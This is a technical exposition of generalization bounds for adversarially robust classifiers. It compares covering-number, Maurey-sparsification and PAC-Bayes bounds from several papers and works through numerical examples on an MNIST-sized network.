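*On the Hardness of Robustness Transfer* (2023) bounds the adversarial complexity of two-layer ReLU networks by the standard complexity plus terms that depend on the norms of the layers and the data. However, the functions it considers compare the predictions of two networks, so the result does not replace the bound above.

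### The best attack on a one-hidden-layer ReLU network

Awasthi and colleagues also give a bound that depends on the data rather than on the number of weights. It relies on a description of the best attack, and it covers only ReLU networks without intercepts and ℓr attacks with 1 < r < ∞, which excludes the ℓ∞ attack used in most experiments.

They first prove that if ‖x‖r ≥ ε or m < d, some best attack uses the whole budget ε. The case ‖x‖r ≥ ε has a short proof. Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number λ multiplies its output by λ. So if a worst input lies strictly inside the permitted ball, the attacker can scale it up or down, whichever does not raise the margin, until it reaches the edge. This argument can fail only when the ball contains the origin in its interior, because scaling down may then end at the origin, as in the earlier example f(x) = |x| at x = 0.1.

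For ℓ2 attacks, there is an explicit formula. Sort the hidden units by their state at the attacked input: on (a_j·x′ > 0), off (a_j·x′ < 0) or at the threshold (a_j·x′ = 0). Let c be the part of x that lies in the span of the a_j at the threshold, and let g be the part of Σ v_j·a_j, summed over the units that are on, that is orthogonal to that span. If g is not zero, then

x′ = x − c − y·√(ε² − ‖c‖²)·g/‖g‖

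The attacker spends part of the budget on moving some units to their thresholds and the rest on moving against the remaining gradient.

### The ε-adversarial growth function

Each training example has a pattern that shows whether each unit is on, off or at the threshold after the best attack. For fixed weights, the ε-adversarial growth function is the number of different patterns in the sample.

For example, take f(x) = ρ(x₁) + ρ(x₂) with an ℓ2 attack and three training points, all with label +1. The table gives the attacked points and the states of the two units.

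| Point | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | (2.29, 2.29): on, on | (1.59, 1.59): on, on |
| (3, 1) | (2.29, 0.29): on, on | (1.27, 0): on, threshold |
| (3, −3) | (2, −3): on, off | (1, −3): on, off |
| Number of patterns | 2 | 3 |

With ε = 2, the attacker gains nothing by pushing the second coordinate of (3, 1) below 0, so it uses the rest of the budget on the first coordinate.

Within a group of examples that share a pattern, the network is one linear function, and the linear argument applies. A group of size k contributes √k, and if there are at most Π groups, these square roots add up to at most √(nΠ). The groups depend on the weights, however, so the proof adds up the bounds for all possible ways of grouping the sample. Let C be the number of these groupings over all networks in the class, and Π the largest number of groups in any of them. For p = 2, the result is

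Rad(F̃) ≤ WΛ · (X + εA)/√n · C·√Π

where X is the ℓ2 norm of the vector that holds each pixel's largest absolute value in the sample.

This bound can improve on the general bound when C·√Π is smaller than √(m(d + 1)·log(36n)), which is about 1,070 with 784 pixels, 100 hidden units and 60,000 images. If the class is so narrow that every network groups the images in the same way (C = 1) and there are 1,000 groups, C·√Π is about 32.

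For a full ball of weights, C is usually very large. Suppose there is one hidden unit, two input coordinates and a very small ε. If no two training points lie on the same line through the origin, such a line can split them into groups in n ways. The bound then grows like √n, while the general bound shrinks like √(log n / n). The bound is loose because it sums over all the groupings. A concentration argument would replace the factor C with an extra term of order √(log C / n), but for one unit log C is about d·log n when n is much larger than d, which gives the general bound again.

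Awasthi and colleagues bound Π but not C. They say that a sample shatters a set of hidden units if it produces every on-off pattern of those units. If no unit is at a threshold and the sample cannot shatter more than t units, the number of patterns is at most

1 + m + m(m − 1)/2 + … + (number of ways to choose t of the m units)

For 100 units and t = 2, this is 5,051, far below the 2^100 conceivable patterns.

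They then bound t for ℓ2 attacks when the a_j are orthogonal and all output weights equal 1. For p = 2, suppose each a_j has ℓ2 norm at least b, their squared norms sum to at most τ², and the inputs have ℓ2 norm at most R. The bound is then t ≤ 4τ²R²/(ε²b²). The assumptions on the weights already imply t ≤ τ²/b², which is at least four times smaller because the theorem requires inputs of norm at least ε, so the theorem's bound doesn't show that stronger attacks limit shattering. The result can be useful for p < 2, when the weights are spread over many pixels and each image uses only a few.

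The proof of the data-dependent bound also has a gap. It uses one perturbation for all the examples in a group, which is correct if they have the same label and no unit is at a threshold, but can fail otherwise. In the example with ε = 2, the points (3, 1) and (3, 0.5) have the same pattern, but the attacker lowers the second coordinate by 1 for the first point and by 0.5 for the second.

### Why the method stops at one hidden layer

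Xiao and colleagues argue that this approach does not extend to deep networks because it relies on a closed form for the best attack, which becomes intractable with more layers. However, the scaling argument works at any depth, so if ‖x‖r ≥ ε, some best attack on a deep ReLU network without intercepts also uses the whole budget.

The formula for the direction is harder to extend to deeper networks. With one hidden layer, a unit is at its threshold on the plane a_j·x′ = 0, which depends only on that unit's weights. The threshold of a unit in the second hidden layer is a surface that bends wherever a first-layer unit switches on or off. A pattern must then include the states of the units in every layer, and the active weights in each group become products of several matrices. Awasthi and colleagues give no growth function for this case.

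This objection applies to the data-dependent bound but not to the general one. The proof of the general bound uses only the fact that a worst input exists and that two networks can be compared at the worst input of one of them, so it needs no formula for the attack. Xiao and colleagues later used the same kind of comparison to prove their bound for deep networks, and for two layers it also removes the factor √(log n).

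## A covering-number bound for deep networks

Xiao and colleagues used the comparison of two networks at a single attacked input to prove a bound for networks of any depth, which they posted in 2022 and published in revised form in 2026. Their proof constructs a cover of the weight matrices instead of the network's outputs, so it does not require finding the worst input. However, the resulting bound depends on the total number of weights in the network.

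The network is

f(x) = W_l ρ( W_{l−1} ρ( … ρ(W₁x) … ) )

where the matrix Wⱼ of layer j has norm at most Mⱼ and turns h_{j−1} numbers into hⱼ numbers. The first layer reads the input, so h₀ = d, and a binary classifier has a single output, so h_l = 1. The activation ρ is 1-Lipschitz with ρ(0) = 0, as ReLU is. Every training input has ℓr norm at most B, and P is the total number of weights.

### Why fixed inputs matter

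For ordinary networks there are two standard ways to bound the Rademacher complexity layer by layer, and an attack breaks both.

The first is layer peeling. Write f(x) = W_l·g(x), where g(x) is the output of everything below the last layer. The signed sum is then

Σσᵢ W_l·g(xᵢ) = W_l · Σσᵢ g(xᵢ) ≤ M_l · ‖Σσᵢ g(xᵢ)‖

The last layer is now outside the sum and contributes only the factor M_l. The remaining sum has the same inputs but one fewer layer, so the same step applies again. In 2018, Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir refined this argument to get a bound of order B√l·∏Mⱼ/√n, where B is the largest ℓ2 norm of an input. Their bound does not depend on width.

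Under attack this step fails because removing a layer changes the worst input, a problem the tree transform avoids. Suppose a network has two hidden units ρ(x) and ρ(−x), the input is x = 0.1 with label −1, and ε = 0.5. The attacker wants to raise the output, so the worst input is 0.6 with output weights (1, 0) and −0.4 with output weights (0, 1). The first layer is the same in both networks but receives different inputs.

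The second way is the covering argument of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017). It covers all possible outputs of layer 1 on the training set, then covers the possible outputs of layer 2 for each member of that first cover, and so on. The logarithms of the cover sizes add up. Each step needs a fixed matrix of inputs to the current layer, but an attack makes those inputs depend on the weights of later layers, which the argument has not covered yet.

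A cover for clean data may also fail to cover adversarial losses. Suppose the loss is w·x for a single number x. At x = 0, the models w = 1 and w = 2 both have loss 0, so either can represent the other in any cover. An attack of radius 0.5 raises their losses to 0.5 and 1.

### The intermediate adversarial example

Let h₁ and h₂ be the losses of two models, and h̃₁ and h̃₂ their adversarial losses. The lemma states that for every example (x, y) there is a permitted input x̄ with

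|h̃₁(x, y) − h̃₂(x, y)| ≤ |h₁(x̄, y) − h₂(x̄, y)|

Xiao and colleagues call x̄ an intermediate adversarial example. Each model is evaluated at its own worst input on the left side, while both are evaluated at the same input on the right.

The proof applies to losses the same comparison that Awasthi and colleagues made for margins. We assume that the set of permitted inputs is compact (closed and bounded, in this setting) and that the losses are continuous in the input, so each loss reaches its maximum.

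Call the model with the larger adversarial loss h₁, and let x̄ be its worst input. Then h̃₁ equals h₁(x̄, y), and h̃₂ is at least h₂(x̄, y) because x̄ is a permitted input. Subtracting gives

0 ≤ h̃₁ − h̃₂ ≤ h₁(x̄, y) − h₂(x̄, y)

The worst input of the other model can violate the inequality. For the same loss w·x, now with x = 1 and ε = 0.5, the model w = 2 has its largest loss, 3, at x = 1.5, and the model w = −1 has its largest loss, −0.5, at x = 0.5. The adversarial losses differ by 3.5. At 1.5, the two losses are 3 and −1.5, which differ by 4.5, so the inequality holds. At 0.5, they are 1 and −0.5, which differ by only 1.5, so it fails.

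The lemma holds for any compact set of permitted changes, not only norm balls, and for models other than networks. The set could be a finite list of rotations of an image, for example. The lemma does not determine where x̄ lies, which depends on both models and on the example, so the rest of the proof has to work for every permitted input.

### A linear model in one dimension

Xiao and colleagues illustrate the method with f(x) = wx, where x is a single number with |x| ≤ B and |w| ≤ M. The worst-case margin for the label +1 is the smallest value of wx′ with x′ within ε of x. By the lemma (applied to minima instead of maxima), two weights w₁ and w₂ have worst-case margins that differ by at most

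|w₁x̄ − w₂x̄| ≤ |w₁ − w₂|·(B + ε)

because every permitted input has absolute value at most B + ε. Two weights within ζ/(B + ε) of each other therefore have worst-case margins within ζ.

It remains to cover the interval from −M to M. A grid point covers a stretch of length 2ζ/(B + ε), and the interval has length 2M, so

number of grid points = M(B + ε)/ζ

rounded up. With M = B = 1 and ζ = 0.01, the cover has 100 members without an attack and 110 at ε = 0.1. The only effect of the attack is to make the inputs slightly larger.

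Xiao and colleagues say that this argument recovers the known bound for linear classifiers, which is true up to a constant in one dimension but not in higher dimensions. In d dimensions, the number of grid points needed grows like the d-th power of M(B + ε)/ζ, and the logarithm of that number adds a factor of √d that is not in the theorem of Yin and colleagues.

### Swapping one layer at a time

The cover for a deep network is built from one finite list of matrices per layer. The matrices on the list for layer j have norm at most Mⱼ, and every permitted Wⱼ lies within δⱼ of some Wⱼ′ on that list. Each member of the cover is a network f′ that takes one matrix from each list. It remains to show that the adversarial losses of f and f′ are close when each Wⱼ is close to Wⱼ′.

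Let the loss change by at most L times the Euclidean distance between two outputs. The intermediate example x̄ of f and f′ then gives

|adversarial loss of f − adversarial loss of f′| ≤ L · ‖f(x̄) − f′(x̄)‖

Both networks now have the same input, and one can turn f into f′ by replacing W₁ with W₁′, then W₂ with W₂′, and so on up to the last layer. The output changes by at most the sum of the changes from these l replacements.

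Consider the replacement in layer j. The layers below it are identical before and after the swap, so layer j receives the same vector z both times. Each lower layer can stretch a vector by at most its norm, and ρ never stretches it, so the length of z is at most M₁···M_{j−1} times the ℓ2 norm of x̄. Replacing Wⱼ with Wⱼ′ changes the layer's output by at most δⱼ times the length of z. The layers above can magnify this change by at most M_{j+1}···M_l. The swap in layer j therefore changes the output by at most

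δⱼ · (product of all the norm bounds except Mⱼ) · ‖x̄‖₂

A network with three layers of one ReLU unit each illustrates the estimate. Every weight is initially 1, and x̄ = 1.1. Changing the weights to 0.9 one layer at a time lowers the output from 1.1 to 0.99, then to 0.891 and finally to 0.802. The three changes are 0.110, 0.099 and 0.089, which add up to about 0.298, below the estimate of 3 × 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.33.

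The ℓ2 norm of x̄ follows from the attack. Its ℓr norm is at most B + ε, and its ℓ2 norm is at most max{1, d^(1/2−1/r)} times that. This is the dimension factor of the linear theorem for p = 2, equal to 1 for ℓ2 attacks and √d for ℓ∞ attacks. Write

U = max{1, d^(1/2−1/r)} · (B + ε) · M₁···M_l

which is also an upper limit on the size of any output that the attacker can provoke. Adding up the swaps shows that the chosen lists give a cover at accuracy

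ζ = L·U·( δ₁/M₁ + … + δ_l/M_l )

The number of networks in this cover is the product of the lengths of the lists. This gives the induction lemma of Xiao and colleagues, which bounds the log covering number of the adversarial losses at accuracy ζ by the sum, over layers j, of the log covering number of layer j's weight matrices at accuracy δⱼ.

The lists do not depend on the training data. The cover in Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky's argument approximates the products of the weights with their inputs, which fails when the inputs are perturbed. Here the cover approximates only the weights, and the bound depends on the inputs only through their size. The two networks can therefore be compared at any intermediate example in the permitted set.

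### The Frobenius-norm theorem

What remains is to count matrices. The matrices of layer j with Frobenius norm at most Mⱼ form a ball in hⱼ·h_{j−1} dimensions, and Awasthi and colleagues had already used the fact that a ball of radius M in D dimensions has a cover of at most (3M/δ)^D points. Dividing the allowed error evenly among the layers means δⱼ = ζMⱼ/(l·L·U), and then

log N(ζ) ≤ P · log( 3l·L·U/ζ )

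Dudley's integral also needs an upper limit on the size of the functions. Subtract from every adversarial loss the loss of the network whose weights are all zero. For the ramp loss this is the constant 1, and subtracting a constant does not change the Rademacher complexity, because a random sign times a constant averages to zero. The remaining functions have size at most L·U. With ζ = L·U·t, the integral becomes

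Rad(adversarial losses) ≤ 12·L·U·√(P/n) · ∫ √( log(3l/t) ) dt, with t running from 0 to 1

The average of log(1/t) over this range is 1, so the integral is at most √(1 + log(3l)). Since log(3l) is greater than 1, this is at most √(2·log(3l)). The constant is then 12√2, or about 17. Xiao and colleagues state the theorem with 24:

Rad(adversarial losses) ≤ 24·L · max{1, d^(1/2−1/r)} · (B + ε) · M₁···M_l · √( P·log(3l)/n )

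If the activation is Lρ-Lipschitz instead of 1-Lipschitz, the bound has an extra factor of Lρ^(l−1).

Let h be the largest layer size, counting the input as a layer. A network with l layers has at most l·h² weights, so for L = 1 and attacks with r ≤ 2 the bound is of order

(B + ε) · h · √(l·log l) · ∏Mⱼ / √n

Because h is the largest layer width, counting the input, a network with narrow hidden layers still has h = 784 on MNIST. Whenever the layers differ in size, the exact number of weights gives a smaller value than this formula.

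Xiao and colleagues describe the result as the first bound on the adversarial Rademacher complexity of deep networks. The claim is narrow, since *On the Generalization Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (Mustafa, Lei and Kloft, 2022) had bounded the robust risk a few months earlier, including for deep networks. Its bounds depend on the robust training risk, the complexity of the function class and the set of perturbations, and for smooth losses they can shrink faster than 1/√n.

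For a single layer (L = 1), 784 pixels and an ℓ2 attack, the theorem gives a bound of about 700·W(B + ε)/√n when the weights have ℓ2 norm at most W. The linear theorem gives at most W(B + ε)/√n for the same classifiers. A factor of 28 in this gap is the square root of the number of weights, and the rest comes from constants and logarithms.

Xiao and colleagues also find that their bound depends on depth and width in a way comparable to the bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky. Apart from logarithms, the size factor of the older bound lies between l^(3/2) and l^(3/2)·h, depending on the weights. It is near the lower end when a few directions dominate each weight matrix. The new summary formula always contains the factor h√(l·log l), so the two bounds are comparable only towards the upper end of that range. In *Bridging the Gap*, Xiao and colleagues later obtained a sharper dependence on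 network size.

The older bound also contains spectral norms where the new one has Frobenius norms. The new theorem holds with spectral norms for the Mⱼ too, because the proof above uses only two properties of the Frobenius norm, and the spectral norm shares them. Each norm is at least the largest factor by which the matrix stretches a vector, and its ball has a cover of (3M/δ)^D points. For a 100 × 100 matrix with random entries of ±0.1, the Frobenius norm is 10 and the spectral norm about 2.

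### Row norms, several classes and the two-layer case

The second theorem measures each matrix by its (1, ∞)-norm, the largest ℓ1 norm of any row. This norm limits how much a layer can raise the largest coordinate of its input, so the proof can follow the ℓ∞ norm of x̄ through the network instead of its ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm is never larger than the ℓr norm, and the dimension factor disappears for every attack:

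Rad(adversarial losses) ≤ 24·L · (B + ε) · M₁···M_l · √( P·log(3l)/n )

The printed theorem leaves out L, the Lipschitz constant of the loss, although the induction lemma includes it for both norms.

This bound lacks the factor of √d, but it is better only for some networks. If all the weights in a layer have the same size and the attack is in the ℓ∞ norm, the two theorems give the same value for a binary classifier, because the larger (1, ∞)-norms offset the missing factor. The (1, ∞) bound is smaller when each unit depends on only a few inputs. For example, the 100 × 100 identity matrix has (1, ∞)-norm 1 and Frobenius norm 10. The Frobenius bound is smaller when most of the weight is in a few units. A matrix of the same size with one row of entries 0.1 and zeros elsewhere has Frobenius norm 1 and (1, ∞)-norm 10.

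For K classes, the network has K outputs and the loss is the ramp loss of the margin. A change in the scores can lower the correct one and raise a rival, so the margin changes by at most twice the largest change in any score. The loss is therefore 2/γ-Lipschitz, and the constant 24·L in the Frobenius theorem becomes 48/γ. (For Euclidean distances √2/γ is enough, because only two scores matter at once, which would lower 48 to about 34.)

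The bound has no separate factor for the number of classes, K, because the covering argument treats the loss as one function of all the scores instead of splitting it into K parts. For linear models, the bound of Yin and colleagues has a factor of K^(3/2), and that of Khim and Loh has a factor of K. Xiao and colleagues warn that their bound still depends on K through the size and norm of the last layer. If each class's output weights have ℓ2 norm 1, the last matrix has Frobenius norm √K, so with ten classes the norm raises the bound by a factor of about 3.2. The extra weights raise it very little.

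For networks with one hidden layer of m units, the theorem improves the rate of the earlier bound by Awasthi and colleagues. That bound contains √(m(d + 1)·log(36n)), and the new one replaces the logarithm with a constant. Xiao and colleagues call their result strictly tighter, which is true of the rate, but the new bound is larger at any realistic sample size. For n = 60,000, the old factor √(log(36n)) is about 3.8, while the new constant 24·√(log 6) is about 32. The new bound becomes smaller only when log(36n) exceeds about 1,030.

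We can compare the older and new bounds on the network with 100 evenly spread hidden units from the previous sections. Its output weights are 0.1 each, so their ℓ1 norm is 10 and their ℓ2 norm is 1. Each row of the first layer has ℓ2 norm 1, so the layer's Frobenius norm is 10. The product of the norms is 10 in both bounds. Under an ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.1, the older bound on the complexity of the margins is about 1,350, and the new one is about 11,300.

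Awasthi and colleagues use a single fine cover, which leaves a logarithm of n in the bound but gives a constant close to 1. Dudley's integral uses many covers, which removes the logarithm but introduces a factor of 12.

### A worked example

Take a binary classifier for MNIST-sized images with layers of 784, 100, 100 and 1 units. It has

78,400 + 10,000 + 100 = 88,500 weights

Let n = 60,000, and let pixel values range from 0 to 1, so B = 1. The attack is in the ℓ∞ norm with ε = 0.1. Suppose every Frobenius norm is at most 1, the loss takes values in [0, 1], and L = 1. The theorem then gives about 1,300, the product of four factors.

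| Factor | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 24·√(log 9) | 35.6 | Dudley's integral and the three layers |
| √784 | 28 | measuring the attack in ℓ∞ and the weights in ℓ2 |
| √(88,500/60,000) | 1.21 | more weights than images |
| B + ε | 1.1 | size of the attacked inputs |

The Rademacher complexity of losses in [0, 1] is at most 1/2, so the bound is vacuous by a factor of more than 2,600. Norm bounds of 1 are also generous, because the trained networks that Xiao and colleagues measured have products of norms many orders of magnitude larger.

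The attack accounts for little of this, since the same formula gives about 1,210 with ε = 0. In this proof, an ℓ∞ attack only changes B to B + ε. The peeling bound of Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir for the same network without an attack is about 0.06, up to a constant, if the images have ℓ2 norm 8.4. Nearly all of the difference comes from losing the peeling argument, which even a tiny attack rules out.

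The bound of 1,300 is larger than necessary because its factor of 28 comes from allowing for an image with every pixel equal to 1. For images of ℓ2 norm 8.4, using the previous section's limit of 11.2 on the norm after the attack lowers the bound to about 480. If the norm bounds of 1 apply to (1, ∞)-norms instead, the bound is about 48, but for a different class of networks.

A larger saving comes from the loss itself. The theorem allows the losses to be as large as L·U, which is 30.8 here, although they never exceed 1. Subtract 1/2 from every loss, so that all values lie between −1/2 and 1/2, and use one cover at accuracy ζ = 0.1 in place of Dudley's integral. Massart's lemma then gives

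Rad(adversarial losses) ≤ 0.1 + ½·√( 2·log N(0.1)/n )

The logarithm of the cover size is at most 88,500·log(2,772), or about 700,000. The bound is about 2.5.

This is 500 times smaller than the theorem's value but still five times the largest possible complexity. The norms now appear only inside the logarithm, so a tenfold increase in their product would raise the bound only to about 2.8. The bound now depends mainly on the number of weights per training image.

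The result stays above 1/2 because the cover is so large. Rounding each loss to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 covers every possible pattern of losses on 60,000 images, including patterns no network produces. This cover has 5^60,000 members, and its logarithm is about 97,000. The cover of the weights has a logarithm of 700,000, so at this accuracy it gives a weaker bound than using only the fact that losses lie between 0 and 1. With 88,500 weights and 60,000 images, the same is true at every accuracy.

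The published theorem is in fact vacuous for every fully connected network on a dataset of this size, whatever its norms. With the ramp loss, L is 1/γ. If γ is larger than U, no training example can have a margin above γ, and the training term of the bound is already 1. If γ is at most U, then L·U is at least 1. A network that reads 784 pixels has at least 784 weights, so the complexity term is at least

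24·√( 784·log(3)/60,000 ) ≈ 2.9

The version of the bound with the single cover and the capped loss would fall below 1/2 for the network with 88,500 weights only after about 1.8 million training images.

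## Reducing the dependence on network size

Because the loss cannot exceed 1, a single cover of the weights gives the 784–100–100–1 network a bound of about 2.5, compared with 1,300 from the published theorem. The same limit on the loss can be used in Dudley's integral, but both bounds still depend on the number of weights. To avoid this, a bound has to cover something other than the full set of weights, and several papers have tried to do so in the adversarial setting.

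### Capping the loss in Dudley's integral

The cover of the weight matrices satisfies log N(ζ) ≤ P·log(3l·L·U/ζ), where P is the number of weights, L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, and U is the largest output the attacker can cause. The published theorem integrates up to L·U, but the integral can stop at 1/2, because a loss between 0 and 1 has absolute value at most 1/2 after the same shift by 1/2 used for the single cover.

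Between 0 and 1/2, the average of log(1/ζ) is 1 + log 2. The average of log N is therefore at most P·(log(6l·L·U) + 1), and the integral is at most half the square root of that. Multiplying by Dudley's factor of 12 gives

Rad(adversarial losses) ≤ 6 · √( P·(log(6l·L·U) + 1) / n )

For the example network, U is 30.8, the bracket is about 7.3 and P/n is about 1.48, so the capped bound is about 20. As with the single cover, the layer norms have little effect on this bound. If their product were a billion instead of 1, the capped bound would rise from 20 to 39, while the published bound would rise from 1,300 to 1.3 trillion.

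The factor of 12 in Dudley's integral makes this bound worse than the 2.5 from the single cover. For this network, the bound falls below 1/2 only with about 93 million training images, compared with 1.8 million for the single cover.

### Sampling a matrix instead of listing its weights

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky avoid counting weights by using Maurey's sparsification lemma, which approximates a matrix by random sampling. Let t be the sum of the absolute values of all entries of W. If we draw one entry with probability proportional to its absolute value, replace it with t times its sign, and set all other entries to 0, the expected value of the resulting matrix is W.

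Now average k independent draws. For w = (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and k = 10, the outcome that picks the four entries 4, 3, 2 and 1 times reproduces w exactly. In general, let X be the matrix whose columns are the inputs. The lemma guarantees an outcome W′ with

‖W′X − WX‖ ≤ t·‖X‖/√k

in the Frobenius norm. A matrix with m entries has at most (2m)^k outcomes, and these form the cover. For the 784 × 100 layer, an accuracy of t‖X‖/10 requires k = 100, and the logarithm of the list's length is about 1,200. A grid over all the weights has a logarithm of at least the order of 78,400.

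The best outcome W′ depends on X, and an attack makes X vary with the network.

### Adding the attacks to the training set

Mustafa and colleagues make the inputs fixed again. They assume that moving the perturbation by some distance changes the loss by at most τ times that distance. They choose a finite list of permitted perturbations such that every permitted perturbation lies within ζ/(2τ) of one on the list, then replace each training example with one perturbed copy for each listed perturbation.

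A network's largest loss over the copies of an example is never above its adversarial loss and at most ζ/2 below it. So if the losses of two networks differ by at most ζ/2 on every copy, their adversarial losses differ by at most ζ. Because the attacker can choose any copy, the cover must be a sup-norm cover, which is accurate on every copy and not just on average.

For a single pixel with an attack radius of 0.1, τ = 5 and ζ = 0.2, five perturbations are enough. For 784 pixels, the same spacing requires 5^784 copies of each image. The bound grows much more slowly than the number of copies, because sup-norm covers of linear functions and networks depend only on the logarithm of the number of examples. That logarithm is about 1,260 here, and its square root, about 36, multiplies the bound.

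Let sⱼ limit the spectral norm of layer j and Fⱼ its Frobenius norm, and let R be the largest ℓ2 norm of any input that the attacker can produce. If the training inputs have ℓ2 norm at most b, then R is at most b + max{1, d^(1/2−1/r)}·ε. For the ramp loss with margin γ and an ℓ∞ attack, Mustafa and colleagues bound the robust generalization gap by

C · l · R · ∏sⱼ · √( Σ Fⱼ²/sⱼ² ) · Λ / (γ√n)

plus the usual term for an unrepresentative sample and 8/n. C is an unspecified constant, and Λ is of order √d times logarithms. The proof assumes Lipschitz activations. In the last layer, sⱼ is the largest ℓ2 norm of a row, so the number of classes enters directly only through a logarithm.

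The input dimension d appears twice in the bound. One factor of √d comes from the norm mismatch inside R, which also occurs for linear classifiers, and disappears for ℓ2 attacks. The other comes from the size of the perturbation list. For linear classifiers, this second factor is an artefact of the method, since the exact formula for the worst-case margin does not contain it. Mustafa and colleagues acknowledge that the older linear bounds are better than theirs when the number of classes is below √d.

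The second factor depends on the number of parameters that describe the attack, not on the number of pixels. If an attacker can only apply a linear transformation to an image, such as a rotation or a shear, four numbers describe the attack, and the d inside Λ becomes 4. Mustafa and colleagues work out this case and describe their result as the first such bound for an attack that is not an additive ℓr perturbation. They also say these transformations leave the norm of the image unchanged. This is roughly true of rotations and shears, but their definition also allows a twofold zoom, which can nearly double the norm.

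They prove a second type of bound for a smoothed ramp loss. If the robust training loss is zero, this bound shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. But the constants are large. At γ = 1 and n = 60,000, the 1/n term is at least 87 for any network.

### A cover that works for every input

In *Bridging the Gap*, Xiao and colleagues keep Maurey's lemma but change the definition of a cover. A uniform cover of a layer is a list of matrices such that, for every set of inputs the layer can receive under attack and every permitted W, some matrix on the list gives nearly the same outputs as W on those inputs. Maurey's list qualifies because it contains all possible outcomes of the sampling and does not depend on the inputs.

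The proof takes one uniform cover per layer, compares two networks at their intermediate adversarial example, and adds up the errors of the layers as Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky do. Let tⱼ limit the sum of the absolute values of the entries in layer j. The theorem bounds the robust generalization gap, up to constants and logarithms, by

L · R · ∏sⱼ · ( Σ (tⱼ/sⱼ)^(2/3) )^(3/2) / √n

It assumes that the loss is L-Lipschitz with values in [0, 1], and that the activations are 1-Lipschitz and map 0 to 0. For other Lipschitz activations, their constants multiply the bound. The permitted changes can form any set of bounded size, not only an ℓr ball. Without an attack, R becomes b and the formula is the one in the first version of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky's paper. The width and the input dimension appear explicitly only in logarithms. (The covering theorem behind this result, as printed,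 lacks several squares and a factor of n that the final rate requires.)

The proof has a gap because its choices are circular. The matrix chosen from a uniform cover may depend on the input, but the input here is an intermediate adversarial example, which depends on both networks, including the one built from the chosen matrices.

Suppose, for example, that the attacker can choose between the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the loss is 1 − w·x. The list consists of the models A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and the model to approximate is w = (1, 1). A gives the same output as w at the first input, and B does at the second, so the list meets the definition perfectly for w. But the adversarial loss of w is 0, while those of A and B are both 1, so neither approximates w under attack.

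The theorem survives at the cost of another logarithm. Use the same random sampling, but measure the distance between W and the average of k draws in the spectral norm. Standard inequalities for sums of random matrices show that the expected distance is at most

2t · √( 2·log(h + h′) / k )

for a layer with h inputs and h′ outputs. Some outcome is therefore close to W at every input at once, so the input can no longer force a different choice of matrix. The layer-by-layer argument for covers of the weight matrices then applies without change, and the best division of the error among the layers gives the formula above.

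For the 784 × 100 layer, this repair multiplies the bound by about 7, and keeping the sampled matrices within the spectral-norm limits multiplies it by at most another factor of 2. The spectral-norm version of Maurey's lemma applies to the cover of the weight matrices. *Bridging the Gap* dismisses this cover on the grounds that Maurey's lemma does not apply to it, which is true only of the original lemma.

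### Noise in the weights

PAC-Bayes analysis also gives bounds that depend on spectral norms, without using a cover. It measures how much random noise a trained network's weights can tolerate. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro used it in 2018 for networks that are not under attack.

Suppose that adding independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every weight changes no margin by more than γ/4, with probability at least 1/2. Then the error rate exceeds the share of training examples with margin at most γ by no more than a term of order √(K/n), where K = ΣFⱼ²/(2σ²) measures how far the noisy weights are from the same noise centred on zero. For fixed Fⱼ, a network that tolerates more noise has a smaller K and therefore a smaller bound.

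The layers determine how much noise is tolerable. If every layer has at most h inputs and h outputs, the noise matrix of a layer has a spectral norm of about σ√h, up to a logarithm. Swapping the layers one at a time, as in the proof for covers, changes the output by at most about R·∏sⱼ·Σ σ√h/sⱼ. We can rescale the layers of a ReLU network to have equal spectral norms without changing its output. Setting the change to γ/4 and solving for σ then gives, up to constants and logarithms,

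gap ≤ R · l · √h · ∏sⱼ · √( Σ Fⱼ²/sⱼ² ) / (γ√n)

This argument carries over to the true adversarial loss. By the intermediate example, the worst-case margins of the noisy and original networks differ by at most the largest difference between their scores at any one permitted input. The limit on the noise holds for all inputs at once, so the order of choices causes no difficulty. The only change is that R must cover attacked inputs, both in the training set and in new data.

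Farnia, Zhang and Tse used PAC-Bayes to derive generalization bounds under known attack algorithms. Xiao, Sun and Luo later extended the analysis in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2023).

The formula above is the same as that of Mustafa and colleagues, except that it has √h where theirs has √d. Since h is the largest layer width, counting the input as a layer, the two formulas agree whenever the input is the widest layer.

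### The bounds side by side

The table gives every bound on the gap in the same notation, without constants and logarithms. Each formula except the capped one is multiplied by R/(γ√n). The last two columns evaluate the bounds for two networks with layers of 784, 100, 100 and 1 units and spectral norm 1 in every layer. Both columns use γ = 1, n = 60,000, images of ℓ2 norm 8.4 and an ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.1, so R is 11.2.

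In the dense network, all weights in a layer have the same size and random signs. In the sparse network, the first two layers pass on ten of their inputs unchanged and drop the rest, and the last layer gives those ten equal weights.

| Bound | Formula | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, 2022, Frobenius norms | ∏Fⱼ · √P | 500 | 140 |
| The same with spectral norms | ∏sⱼ · √P | 14 | 14 |
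| Loss capped at 1 | √(P/n) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Mustafa and colleagues | ∏sⱼ · l√d · √(ΣFⱼ²/sⱼ²) | 34 | 18 |
| PAC-Bayes with the intermediate example | ∏sⱼ · l√h · √(ΣFⱼ²/sⱼ²) | 34 | 18 |
| Xiao and colleagues, 2024 | ∏sⱼ · (Σ(tⱼ/sⱼ)^(2/3))^(3/2) | 160 | 1.8 |
| Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, no attack | ∏sⱼ · (Σ(gⱼ/sⱼ)^(2/3))^(3/2) | 6.3 | 1.1 |

In the last row, gⱼ is the (2, 1)-norm of layer j and R is 8.4. Every entry is vacuous even without the constants and logarithms.

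For the sparse network, the 2024 bound is by far the smallest norm-based bound under attack. For the dense network, it is more than ten times the bound based on the number of weights and spectral norms. The 2024 bound has no explicit width factor, but it depends on the sum of absolute weights, which grows with the width. In an h × h layer with random signs, the ratio tⱼ/sⱼ of this sum to the spectral norm is about h^(3/2)/2, which is more than the factor of h that the bound was meant to remove.

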